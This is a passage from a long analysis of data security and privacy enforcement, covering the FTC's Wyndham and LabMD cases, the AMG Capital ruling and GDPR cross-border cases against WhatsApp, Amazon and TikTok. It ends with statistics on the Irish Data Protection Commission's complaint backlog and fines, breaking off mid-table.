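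The order was at least more informative than the one against BJ's. The FTC required annual audits under the card industry's own published security standard. An auditor also had to certify that Wyndham treated its franchisees' networks as "untrusted," since the hackers had come in through them. If Wyndham obtained the certifications without misleading anyone, the FTC would consider it to have the security program the order required. Another hotel chain could read this and know what to do, although the FTC could not penalize it for doing something else.

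### The LabMD file

LabMD tested samples for cancer on behalf of doctors. Around 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The billing manager shared the whole "My Documents" folder, which opened it to a network with two to five million people logged in at any time. Between July 2007 and May 2008 the folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people.

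Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that other people were searching for and downloading the file. LabMD declined and removed LimeWire. Meanwhile, Tiversa had been in contact with the FTC, which wanted information about companies with weak security. Tiversa set up a separate entity, the Privacy Institute, to receive the FTC's formal demand, and the FTC received the file in 2009.

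The FTC's August 2013 complaint against LabMD listed seven kinds of failure, such as inadequate training and outdated operating systems, that "taken together" fell short of reasonable security. LabMD fought the charges, and the case became the first data security action the FTC litigated in its own tribunal, according to the National Law Review.

Chief Administrative Law Judge D. Michael Chappell dismissed the complaint after an evidentiary hearing in July 2015. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is "likely to cause" substantial injury, and Chappell took "likely" to mean highly probable. According to *FTC Holds Medical Laboratory Liable for Allegedly Unfair Data Security Practices* (2016), by Ropes & Gray, the law firm that took LabMD's appeal, he found no evidence in the record that anyone intending identity theft had ever opened the file. He also reasoned that disclosure of medical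 information could at most cause emotional harm, which was not enough by itself.

The commissioners reversed him in July 2016 by three votes to none. LabMD had reason to expect this, because they had already voted to bring the case and rejected its motion to dismiss. They considered the disclosure of sensitive medical information a substantial injury even if no one misused it. They also found that exposing the file to millions of users was likely to cause further injury, because both the probability and the severity of the possible harm were high. LabMD had collected data on more than 750,000 patients and, according to the FTC, had never deleted any of it.

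The LabMD decision was more useful than any consent order because the commissioners explained, after a contested trial, what made a company's security unreasonable and why a leak of medical data could be unlawful without proof of theft. The second point mattered to every company that held health records, since the FTC's 1980 letter had ordinarily excluded emotional harm.

### An order that no court could enforce

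The commissioners ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program, hire outside assessors and notify the people in the file. The order would last at least twenty years. LabMD said that it could not comply because it had already closed and had almost no assets. In November 2016, the Eleventh Circuit suspended the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016).

On June 6, 2018, the Eleventh Circuit vacated the order. Writing for the court in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) assumed without deciding that LabMD's negligent security had invaded patients' privacy and was therefore unfair. He did not rule on the commissioners' view that disclosure is itself an injury.

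Tjoflat rejected the order because of what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce it. Suppose the FTC accused LabMD of violating the order because its program lacked some measure, which he called "x." LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. The order does not mention x, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them, and the FTC cannot prove a violation by the required clear and convincing evidence. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could return to demand y and then z, until the court was in effect managing LabMD's business. The vagueness was more serious because each violation, or each day of a continuing one, could carry a penalty of up to $41,484.

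One objection is that courts decide what is reasonable all the time. Tjoflat himself traced the FTC's standard to the law of negligence, in which juries choose between rival experts. But a negligence verdict compensates for harm that has already happened, whereas a company under an FTC order faces daily penalties for misjudging what the agency wants. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* also notes that Tjoflat did not discuss how his ruling fits with "fencing-in." Courts have long allowed such orders, which restrain a proven violator from more than the exact conduct that broke the law.

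He indicated that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it might have obtained a narrow, enforceable order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs. Such an order would have addressed this leak but not the old operating systems or the missing training, which could have caused another.

Solove's blog TeachPrivacy emphasized that the ruling concerned the particular order and did not reject the FTC's theory of unfairness, so the Eleventh Circuit had apparently avoided a conflict with the Third. That is right about the outcome, but Tjoflat also wrote that consumer injury alone does not make a practice unfair, and that the practice must also violate a standard found in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. Ambro had quoted the 1980 letter for nearly the opposite point, that unjustified injury can be enough by itself. Because Tjoflat assumed that LabMD's conduct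 was unfair, his remark did not affect the result, and later judges need not follow it.

### How the FTC rewrote its orders

The wording that the Eleventh Circuit rejected in LabMD was much the same as the FTC had used in its orders since the early 2000s. In January 2020, Andrew Smith, the FTC's head of consumer protection, announced changes to its orders. In *New and improved FTC data security orders*, Smith (2020) wrote that the FTC had been mindful of the LabMD ruling and had also drawn on a public hearing in December 2018. The changes appeared in seven orders from 2019, including ones against the credit bureau Equifax, the router maker D-Link and i-Dressup, a site with online games for children.

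| Part of the order | Earlier orders | Orders from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures | A comprehensive program with "appropriate" safeguards | The same program, plus specific safeguards against the failures alleged, such as encryption, access controls, software patching and yearly staff training |
| Outside assessor | Reviews the program every two years | Must also cite evidence, keep its working papers and win FTC approval every two years |
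| Senior management | Company names the staff responsible | Board receives the written program each year, and a senior officer certifies compliance to the FTC |

The first change responds most directly to Tjoflat. If an order requires encryption and the company does not encrypt, no expert can argue that it complied. The specific duties also show outsiders which remedy the FTC attached to which failure, which the BJ's order did not. Under the new orders, the assessor must also look for gaps in the program. Fenwick's *FTC Toughening Stance on Data Security* notes that earlier orders asked assessors to explain why the existing safeguards were appropriate and to certify that the program worked.

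Critics were not satisfied. Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go on its “Common Law”*, judged that the changes dealt with only a small part of what he and his colleagues had criticized. Meal, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved*, saw no improvement in the new orders. Douglas Meal and David Cohen, who wrote that paper with two others, had represented Wyndham in its appeal.

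The critics are right that the new orders still contain the general duty to run a comprehensive program, and the more specific duties beside it do not make it any clearer. If the FTC tried to fine a company for breaking only the general duty, the company could repeat LabMD's argument. It could not have challenged the wording in court earlier, because it gave up court review when it signed the order.

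### What AMG Capital took away

The FTC's bargaining power also depended on what a company stood to lose by fighting. The agency cannot normally fine first offenders, but for decades it had used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to sue in federal court and make companies repay customers or hand over their profits. Section 13(b) allows a court to issue a "permanent injunction" and does not mention money, but many appeals courts had held that this included the power to order repayment.

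The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading on April 22, 2021, in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC had sued Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans, for deceiving borrowers, and a district court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that an injunction controls future conduct and does not repair past harm. Two years after enacting Section 13(b), Congress had also created a separate route to compensation in Section 19, with conditions attached. Those conditions would have been pointless if the FTC could get the same money without meeting them.

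According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC must now win an administrative case and wait for its order to become final before it can seek money for a first violation of Section 5. It must then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent." LabMD's appeal ended almost five years after the FTC's complaint, so on that timetable it could not have filed the second lawsuit before then. The FTC would also have struggled to show that forgetting to remove LimeWire was dishonest.

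The loss was smaller in data security than in fraud cases. Eli Lilly had paid nothing in 2002, and the terms the FTC announced for Wyndham included no payment. The ruling also did not affect injunctions, penalties for breaking an FTC order or trade rule, or money claims under other statutes such as the children's privacy law. But it made consent orders more important to the FTC. In a case based on Section 5 alone, a company now usually faces a realistic threat of a large payment only if it violates an existing order, and the FTC can carry out that threat only if the order is specific enough to enforce.

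### Two appellate rulings in two decades

| | Wyndham | LabMD |
|---|---|---|
| FTC's involvement begins | 2010, investigation opens | 2009, FTC receives the file |
| Complaint | June 2012 | August 2013 |
| FTC's decision on the merits | None | July 2016 |
| Appellate ruling | August 2015 | June 2018 |
| Complaint to FTC decision | Not applicable | 35 months |
| FTC decision to appellate ruling | Not applicable | 22 months |
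| Complaint to appellate ruling | 38 months | 57 months |

Contested cases took much longer than the early settlements, and by 2018, twenty years after GeoCities, they had produced these two appellate rulings on data security. The Third Circuit decided that the FTC could bring such a case and that Wyndham could have foreseen it, and the Eleventh Circuit decided what an order must contain. Neither court ruled on the merits or decided how much security is enough.

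The difference in penalties explains why the FTC may sue a company for unreasonable security but may not simply order it to be reasonable, though the two rulings can seem to conflict. A first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order without a fine, so a rough warning is acceptable. Breaking the order can bring a daily penalty, so its terms must be more specific.

The commissioners' 2016 opinion in LabMD came closest to a usable precedent. It was a published, reasoned decision on the merits, applicable to any company with medical records. But an appeals court vacated the accompanying order before it became final. Had the order survived, the FTC could have used it to seek penalties from other laboratories, although those laboratories could still have disputed whether the practice was unfair.

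Each appellate ruling binds courts only in its own circuit. The Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and the Eleventh covers Alabama, Georgia and Florida. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling reaches further in practice because a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. A national company facing a vaguely worded order can therefore bring its challenge in the Eleventh Circuit.

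## The WhatsApp decision and cross-border procedure under the GDPR

In the EU, the location of a company's European headquarters determines which national authority handles its cases, whereas in the US a company deals with the FTC wherever it is based. WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, runs its European business from Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took charge of complaints about it.

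In December 2018 the DPC opened an investigation into whether WhatsApp told people enough about what it did with their data. The case passed through every stage of the one-stop shop and then through two EU courts. By February 2026, more than seven years after the investigation began, no EU court had considered whether WhatsApp broke the law.

### From an Irish investigation to a European decision

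The procedure starts by identifying the company's lead authority, which is the authority in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, but if another EU office makes the decisions about personal data and has the power to carry them out, that office counts instead. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and each national authority can pursue it separately.

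Other authorities count as "concerned" if the company has an office in their country, if its conduct substantially affects people there, or if someone has complained to them. The lead authority runs the investigation, and the concerned authorities have a say later. The DPC had received complaints from WhatsApp users and non-users. It opened a general inquiry on its own initiative, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026).

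The lead authority must then send a draft decision to the concerned authorities, which the DPC did on 24 December 2020, two years after it opened its inquiry. The concerned authorities have four weeks to object. An objection has to be "relevant and reasoned," meaning it must dispute whether there was an infringement or whether the planned penalty complies with the GDPR, and explain what is at risk if the draft stands. If nobody objects, the draft binds all the authorities. If somebody does, the lead authority can revise the draft and circulate it again, or refer the dispute to the EDPB.

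The DPC tried and failed to reach a compromise. According to the law firm Erdem & Erdem, it gave WhatsApp a chance to be heard on 23 April 2021 and referred the dispute to the EDPB on 3 June. The EDPB has one month to settle a dispute by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the subject is complex. After that, a simple majority is enough. It adopted its decision on 28 July, just within the two months.

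The EDPB addresses such decisions to the authorities, not the company. The lead authority must then issue a final national decision that follows the EDPB's, normally within a month. The DPC announced its final decision on 2 September 2021, about 33 months after opening the case, and fined WhatsApp €225 million.

### What the other authorities changed

The European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021) records objections to the Irish draft from eight authorities: those of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal, Germany's federal authority, and the authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

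One dispute concerned "legitimate interests." The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. The company must tell people what that interest is. WhatsApp's notice listed interests such as helping businesses understand their customers, but did not make clear which uses of data served which interest. The DPC's draft decision accepted the notice, though DPC staff had disagreed about it, according to GRC World Forums, a compliance news site. The EDPB decided that readers could not work out what WhatsApp was doing and why, and told the DPC to add a finding of infringement.

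Another dispute was about people who had never signed up for WhatsApp. If a user let the app read the address book on their phone, it collected every number in it. WhatsApp deleted the numbers of non-users but kept shortened codes made from them, so that it could connect those people with their friends if they joined later. The draft decision concluded that the codes were no longer personal data because several phone numbers could share one code. The EDPB disagreed because WhatsApp stored each code alongside the users who had a matching number in their address books, and could combine the two to narrow down who the non-user was. WhatsApp therefore had to inform non-users about the codes too.

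| Point in dispute | Irish draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Notice about legitimate interests | Adequate | Infringement |
| Codes made from non-users' numbers | Not personal data | Personal data |
| General principle of transparency | No finding | Infringement |
| Time to comply | Six months | Three months |
| Fine | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |

Every change went against WhatsApp. *CJEU ruling on challenging EDPB decisions*, by the law firm Byrne Wallace Shields, gives the range of fines in the draft, and the final fine was four and a half times the top of that range. Much of the increase came from two points of law. The DPC had used turnover only to check that the fine stayed under the legal maximum, which for these infringements is 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The EDPB said that the fine should also reflect the turnover of the whole corporate group, so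 that it would deter a company of that size. The DPC had also calculated a fine for each infringement but proposed to impose only the one for the gravest. The EDPB said that the total should include the fines for all the infringements, as long as it stays under the maximum for the gravest. The DPC then set four fines, of €90 million, €75 million, €30 million and €30 million.

Neither point was specific to messaging, and the EDPB repeated both in its 2022 guidelines on calculating fines, which every national authority uses. Other companies could also act on the legitimate-interest finding, since most privacy notices list such interests. The WhatsApp decision gave them more guidance than the FTC's early settlements did, because it included a published legal argument and the opposing view.

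### The appeal that stopped at the door

WhatsApp challenged the DPC's decision in the Irish courts and asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the EDPB's decision. On 7 December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case, holding that the EDPB's decision was an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision. An Irish judge who doubted that the EDPB's decision was valid could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

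WhatsApp appealed, and Germany intervened to support the EDPB. The EDPB argued that its decision bound only the national authorities and left the DPC some discretion, as Aidan Healy and Stuart Hunt describe in *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions* (2026). WhatsApp replied that the DPC had no choice on the points that mattered.

The Court of Justice sided with WhatsApp on 10 February 2026. According to the law firm De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges*, the Court separated two questions that the General Court had conflated. The first was whether the EDPB's decision could be challenged at all. It could, because an EU body had adopted it and it bound other parties, namely the national authorities, even though it was not enforceable against WhatsApp itself.

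The second question was whether the decision concerned WhatsApp directly. To meet this test, a company must show that the act changes its legal position and leaves no discretion to whoever carries it out. The EDPB's definitive findings of infringement obliged WhatsApp to change its terms with its users, and the DPC had to accept those findings and raise the fine. The EDPB's power over national authorities thus exposed it to lawsuits from companies.

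The court set aside the 2022 order and sent the case back to the General Court, which now has to decide whether WhatsApp infringed the GDPR. The ruling came 53 months after the DPC's decision. It is final, reasoned and published, and it applies to every company in a similar dispute, but the court did not rule on the merits, including whether the EDPB was right about address books.

The ruling also gives companies a new reason to sue early. According to the GDPR's preamble, a company that could have challenged an EDPB decision directly but missed the deadline of about two months may be unable to question the decision's validity later in a national court. A cautious company will therefore tend to sue in both the EU and national courts.

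Meta has already done so repeatedly. Healy and Hunt list four more actions by Meta companies against EDPB decisions and expect them to go ahead now. Three of them concern decisions that led to Irish fines of €390 million, €5.5 million and €1.2 billion. Including WhatsApp's €225 million fine, about €1.8 billion in fines depends partly on the General Court's decisions.

### Can the EDPB tell an authority what to investigate?

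The WhatsApp dispute was about conduct that the DPC had already examined. A different problem arises if other authorities think the lead authority investigated too little. This happened with complaints that activists filed in 2018, claiming that Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp forced users to accept the use of their data. In its draft decisions, the DPC accepted that the companies could in principle rely on their contracts with users as a legal basis. In December 2022 the EDPB rejected that view for the advertising on Facebook and Instagram. It also told the DPC to open new investigations into matters it had left out, such as whether the services used sensitive data, and to produce new draft decisions.

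The DPC changed its findings and imposed fines, but it refused to start the new investigations and asked the General Court to annul that part of the EDPB's decisions. It argued that the EDPB may settle disputes about a draft but has no general authority to supervise national regulators or assign them work.

On 29 January 2025, the General Court ruled for the EDPB in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), known by its first case number, T-70/23. An objection may concern "whether there is an infringement," and the court reasoned that this can include infringements the draft decision never considered because the investigation was too narrow. The EDPB must settle every issue raised in a valid objection, so it must be able to require the lead authority to investigate further if the file lacks the necessary facts. *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against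 EU data board* (2025), in The Irish Times, reported that the DPC also had to pay the EDPB's costs.

The DPC had a serious argument that letting the EDPB order investigations would weaken its independence. The GDPR protects national authorities from outside instructions, and an authority that must investigate on command has a little less control over its staff and budget. But the EDPB is made up of the national authorities themselves, and without this power a lead authority could keep an issue out of joint review by not investigating it, so a narrow investigation could protect a company throughout the EU.

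The DPC had the right to appeal to the Court of Justice, according to *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It is unclear whether it did. The law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the DPC's 2025 annual report lists the ruling among the year's litigation but mentions no appeal. If the ruling stands, it settles who decides the scope of an investigation, but the users who complained in 2018 still have no answer to the questions the DPC left out.

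### Amazon's fine and a rule that came later

Large European fines can stay unsettled for years even without a dispute in the EDPB. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained about Amazon's advertising in May 2018. Amazon's European headquarters are in Luxembourg, so the case went to that country's authority, the CNPD. In July 2021 the CNPD fined Amazon €746 million, a record at the time, and ordered the company to change its practices. The EDPB did not have to settle any objection to the draft. Luxembourg law treats publication as an additional penalty, so the CNPD could not publish its decision while appeals were pending, and other companies knew the amount of the fine long before they could read the reasons.

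Luxembourg's administrative tribunal upheld the fine in March 2025. On 12 March 2026 the Administrative Court, which hears appeals from the tribunal, annulled it. But the court agreed with the CNPD on most of the substance, as the CNPD (2026) emphasized. Amazon could not rely on legitimate interests for its behavioral advertising, which shows people ads based on what they have viewed and bought, and it had not informed users properly. The order to change its practices no longer mattered because Amazon had complied with it before the hearing.

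The fine failed because of a Court of Justice judgment issued on 5 December 2023, after the CNPD's 2021 decision. The case began in 2019, when the Berlin data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A Berlin court asked the Court of Justice whether an authority may fine a company without showing that anyone was at fault. The GDPR lists intention and negligence among the factors an authority must consider when it decides on a fine, which could mean that they affect only the amount. The Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a company only if the company infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently. The authority does not need to identify the employee responsible, and the company need not have known that it was breaking the law, provided that it could not have been unaware that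 its conduct was an infringement.

The Court of Justice's interpretations normally apply from the day the law took effect, so the 2023 test governed a fine from 2021. The regulator had no warning of that test when it imposed the fine. Usually it is companies that complain of new standards being applied to them retroactively by regulators, as the utility managers did in *Chenery*.

The Luxembourg court also criticized the CNPD for fining Amazon almost automatically once it had found infringements, without fully considering which of the GDPR's other measures would have been most suitable, according to *CNPD decision against Amazon overturned* in the Luxembourg business magazine Paperjam. Both analyses now go back to the CNPD. The test for negligence is not very demanding, but Amazon can argue that the law was unsettled in 2021. The Court of Justice did not rule on whether legitimate interests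 could justify this kind of advertising until July 2023, in a case about Meta. The CNPD can answer that European regulators had been advising companies to get consent for it since 2014.

This outcome is more useful to other companies than the headlines about a scrapped fine suggested, because anyone who runs behavioral advertising can now cite an appellate ruling on the merits that legitimate interests did not cover Amazon's version. The ruling came 56 months after the CNPD's decision, when Amazon had already changed the practice. Days later, an Italian court annulled a much smaller fine against OpenAI, and that dispute may not be over either.

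### TikTok and the duty to show your work

The TikTok case, which the DPC opened on 14 September 2021, concerned employees in China who could open European users' data remotely. The DPC treated this as a transfer to China, even though the data was stored elsewhere. A company may send personal data to a country without adequate privacy laws only if it provides safeguards that keep the protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. On 30 April 2025 the DPC decided that TikTok had failed to show that its safeguards did this. It also found that TikTok's 2021 privacy policy did not name China as a destination. It fined the company €530 million and ordered it to suspend the transfers unless it complied within six months.

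TikTok appealed, and the High Court paused the suspension order until it could decide the appeal. The DPC challenged the pause up to the Irish Supreme Court, where it lost on 30 April 2026, a year after the DPC's decision. The Supreme Court had to settle how Irish judges should weigh requests to pause an order, so its ruling gives little guidance on transfers to China.

On 3 June 2026 the High Court ruled on the appeal itself, and Mr Justice Rory Mulcahy upheld both findings of infringement. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) sets out his reasoning. TikTok relied on *Schrems II*, a 2020 judgment in which the Court of Justice required companies to check the law of the destination country before sending data there. TikTok argued that under this judgment a company had only to satisfy itself that the protection was adequate. Mulcahy thought that would be unworkable. He reasoned that a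 company that must assess foreign law must do so adequately and be able to demonstrate the result. A regulator may therefore find an infringement by identifying a gap in the company's assessment, without investigating Chinese law.

That makes enforcement much easier for a small agency. The DPC does not need to become an expert on the surveillance laws of every country where a company has engineers, and a company with a thin assessment can lose without any evidence that a foreign government looked at the data. TikTok says the Chinese authorities have never asked it for European users' data, but on Mulcahy's reading this would not have been a sufficient defence.

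But he vacated the orders requiring TikTok to make changes. The DPC had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted. It had also concluded, without explaining why, that the privacy measures in Project Clover, TikTok's program for protecting European data, did not justify a different approach. Under *Chenery*, an American court would have rejected an unexplained order in much the same way. The DPC's chair, Des Hogan, said at the end of June that any new sanctions would mean restarting that process, with a new right of appeal (Halpin, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, Reuters).

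Mulcahy dealt with the fine in a separate judgment on 30 June. On 29 July the High Court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the Court of Justice, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. The decision on TikTok's fine has to wait for the answers.

Some Irish appeals cannot produce a ruling like Mulcahy's on the infringements. LinkedIn appealed under section 142 of Ireland's Data Protection Act against fines of €310 million, and Ms Justice Nessa Cahill held that an appeal under that section covers only the decision to fine, according to Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*. TikTok had also appealed under section 150. The section a company appeals under can therefore affect whether a court clarifies the law.

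### Consistency against time

| | WhatsApp | Amazon | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case begins | December 2018 | May 2018, complaint | September 2021 |
| National decision | September 2021 | July 2021 | April 2025 |
| Fine | €225 million | €746 million | €530 million |
| Months to the decision | 33 | 38 | 44 |
| Months from decision to latest court ruling | 53 | 56 | 15 |
| Infringements | No EU court ruling | Mostly upheld | Upheld after 13 months |
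| Fine in court | Undecided | Annulled, back to the CNPD | Questions sent to the Court of Justice |

Joint review took up a fairly small part of the first stage in the WhatsApp and TikTok cases, although critics often blame it for the one-stop shop's slowness. In the WhatsApp case, about eight of the 33 months passed between the draft and the final decision. In the TikTok case, it was a little over two months out of 44. The DPC spent the rest of the time on its own investigations. Without joint review, the public would have had a decision on WhatsApp in early 2021 instead of September, but its content would have been different.

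The case for joint review rests on that difference. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so an Irish mistake about legitimate interests or phone numbers would have applied to users in every member state. The authorities of France, Germany and the others would have had to accept it or look for ways around it. The reversal of the DPC's draft on Facebook's and Instagram's advertising is stronger evidence, because that draft would have let Meta treat users' acceptance of its terms as a sufficient legal basis for the advertising.

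However, the review tends to miss badly justified penalties. A national authority has good reasons to object when a neighbor is too lenient with a company that affects its own residents, but few reasons to object to weak reasoning behind a penalty. In the WhatsApp case, the EDPB did not uphold every objection, but every change it required made the outcome harsher. No authority took the CNPD's draft to the EDPB over the missing analysis of fault. The company has the strongest interest in spotting such errors, and it raises them in court afterwards.

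Most of the delay from joint review comes later, in the courts. WhatsApp can challenge the EDPB's decision in Luxembourg and the DPC's in Dublin, so each court has a reason to wait for the other. Meta also persuaded the High Court to postpone a separate case, its challenge to €265 million in Irish fines, until the EU courts had dealt with WhatsApp's. The DPC had already agreed that the High Court could not decide some of the issues before then, according to Echo Live's *Meta challenge over €265m fines will not be heard*. The Court of Appeal ruled in March 2025 that the case must go ahead. An Irish fine is not payable until a court confirms it, so postponement costs the company very little.

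The Luxembourg and Irish judges accepted most of the regulators' reading of the law but rejected how they had justified the penalties. For a company trying to work out its duties, the legal findings matter more than the fine. But regulators could have avoided some of these defeats by explaining why the company was at fault and why the remedy fit, as the Court of Justice and Mulcahy asked. That would add a few pages to a decision that takes years to prepare. In November 2025, EU lawmakers agreed on a regulation to harmonize how authorities handle cross-border cases, but it governs the authorities and does not shorten the wait for a court ruling.

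## Complaint backlogs at Ireland's Data Protection Commission

The DPC opened its WhatsApp inquiry on its own initiative, but such inquiries occupy only part of its staff. It must also handle complaints from individuals about companies. The FTC collects consumer reports without having to resolve each one, so its lawyers could choose cases like GeoCities and BJ's Wholesale to send a message. A European authority has much less freedom to choose its cases, which limits how much doctrine it can produce.

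### A duty to handle every complaint

Article 57 of the GDPR requires each authority to handle complaints, investigate them "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant the outcome within a reasonable time. A complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 repeats the duty. The DPC must therefore examine every complaint, though it can decide how closely.

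In September 2024, the Court of Justice held in case C-768/21 that a data protection authority that finds an infringement need not impose a fine or use any other corrective power if doing so is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate. That may exceptionally be so when the company has already ended the infringement and made sure it will not happen again. The case arose after an employee of a German savings bank looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined the employee, who confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on, but the customer wanted the authority in the state of Hesse to fine the bank.

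Authorities have less discretion to turn complaints away when they arrive. The GDPR lets them refuse "excessive" requests or charge a fee for them, and the Austrian authority used this power against a man who had filed 77 complaints in about 20 months. In January 2025, in case C-416/23, the Court of Justice ruled that a large number of complaints is not enough. The authority must show that the person intended to abuse the procedure, and must give reasons for refusing or charging.

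Another attempt to turn complaints away failed in 2026. noyb, a privacy group founded by the activist Max Schrems, had complained on an individual's behalf about the cookie banner of the Flemish broadcaster VRT. The Belgian authority dismissed the complaint because noyb, not the individual, was clearly driving it. The Austrian authority disagreed, and the EDPB overturned the dismissal in a decision it published on 14 July, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*. The decision makes it harder for an authority to shorten its queue by questioning who is behind a complaint.

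Complainants can also take the DPC to court if they dislike the result, and one complaint about an exam has kept its lawyers working for much of the past fifteen years. In 2010 a Mr Nowak complained that Chartered Accountants Ireland would not let him see his examination scripts. He obtained his script after a ruling by the Court of Justice, but argued that the DPC had ignored five other points. He lost on all five before the DPC and then in three Irish courts, most recently in September 2025, and he asked the Supreme Court to hear a further appeal.

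### The size of the queue

The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,160 new cases, including requests for advice, up 45 percent from 2024. Of these, 3,385 became formal complaints. The DPC closed 2,569 complaints during the year, 1,691 of which dated from before 2025, so the number of open complaints grew by about 800.

The DPC's resources grew more slowly. Its budget was €29.12 million, about €1 million more than in 2024, and its staff grew from 251 to 295 over the year to the end of 2025. Commissioner Dale Sunderland told the IAPP in November 2025 that about 45 percent of staff worked on complaints, not counting those on large inquiries. That is roughly 130 people, about three times the staff of the FTC's entire privacy division.

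Much of the complaint work has little to do with new technology. About 42 percent of complaints in 2025 were about access requests, in which people ask an organization for a copy of the data it holds on them. The DPC found that most of these arose from other grievances, such as disputes with an employer or over money, or poor customer service.

Cross-border complaints are far fewer, but they involve the multinational companies for which the DPC is lead authority. In 2025 the DPC received 315 valid cross-border complaints and concluded 208. It reported 163 amicable resolutions, in which the complainant accepts an outcome that the DPC has helped to arrange. It also reported six formal decisions and 34 rejections or dismissals. The 34 are probably part of the 208, because the three groups add up to 203, five short of that total. Subtracting the 34 again would understate the backlog.

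The opening stock comes from the DPC (2025), whose report for 2024 gives running totals since the GDPR took effect.

| Cross-border complaints, DPC as lead authority | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received since May 2018, at year-end | 1,612 | 1,927 |
| Concluded since May 2018, at year-end | 1,327 | 1,519 |
| Open at year-end | 285 | 408 |
| Concluded during the year | 145 | 208 |
| Years needed to clear the queue at that pace | 2.0 | 2.0 |

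The number of complaints concluded in 2025 is given as 208, but the running total rose by only 192. The queue therefore grew by 107 on the first count or 123 on the second. On either count, the DPC received about three complaints for every two it closed.

The last row is more favorable to the DPC because the number of complaints it closed in a year grew by 43 percent, as much as the queue did. If the DPC took complaints strictly in order, one filed at the end of either 2024 or 2025 would have waited about two years. In practice, easy complaints settle sooner and contested ones wait much longer. The DPC would have had to close about 50 percent more complaints in 2025 to keep the queue from growing.

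### The dispute over Ireland's record

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, has been the DPC's most persistent critic at home. In 2021 it reported that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. By the DPC's own figures, it had concluded 79 percent of its cross-border complaints by the end of 2025. Besides being four years apart, the figures cover different cases. The ICCL counted only major cases, while the DPC counts every valid complaint, including one from a user who cannot get into an old account, so an authority can close most of its complaints while most of its major cases remain open.

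The ICCL's second count, in *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), covered enforcement across Europe. By late 2022 authorities had taken 159 enforcement measures in EU-level cases, and 64 percent were reprimands, which are formal rebukes without a fine. The ICCL also found that the EDPB had overruled 75 percent of Ireland's decisions in such cases, always toward tougher enforcement. That percentage is based on few decisions, since the DPC's list of fines shows only eight in cross-border cases up to January 2023. But the EDPB had overruled only one decision from any other country.

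According to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*, the ICCL also objected that 83 percent of the cross-border complaints Ireland received ended in amicable resolution. EDPB guidelines advise against amicable resolution for repeat offenses and for cases that affect many people. Amicable resolutions still made up 79 percent of the complaints the DPC concluded in 2024 and 78 percent in 2025.

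noyb's criticism is broader. In noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*, the group used EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023 to argue that authorities across Europe rarely punish anyone. The rate varies a good deal between countries, and Slovakia had the highest, at 6.84 percent, according to PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities*. A low rate is weak evidence of laxity by itself. Many complaints are mistaken or trivial, and the Court of Justice has since confirmed that an authority need not fine every infringement. Delay is a better target. noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* describes waits of three years for a decision on an unlawful cookie banner in Austria, where the law allows six months.

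The DPC can answer the charge of leniency with the size of its fines. It had imposed €4.04 billion by the end of 2025, almost four times as much as second-placed France, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*. Critics reply that companies have paid almost none of it. The page headed *Fines* on the DPC's website, which it last updated in April 2026, lists the status of each one:

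| Status, April 2026 | Amount | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | €20.1 million | Mostly Irish public bodies, banks and small firms, plus Twitter (€450,000) and Meta (€17 million) |
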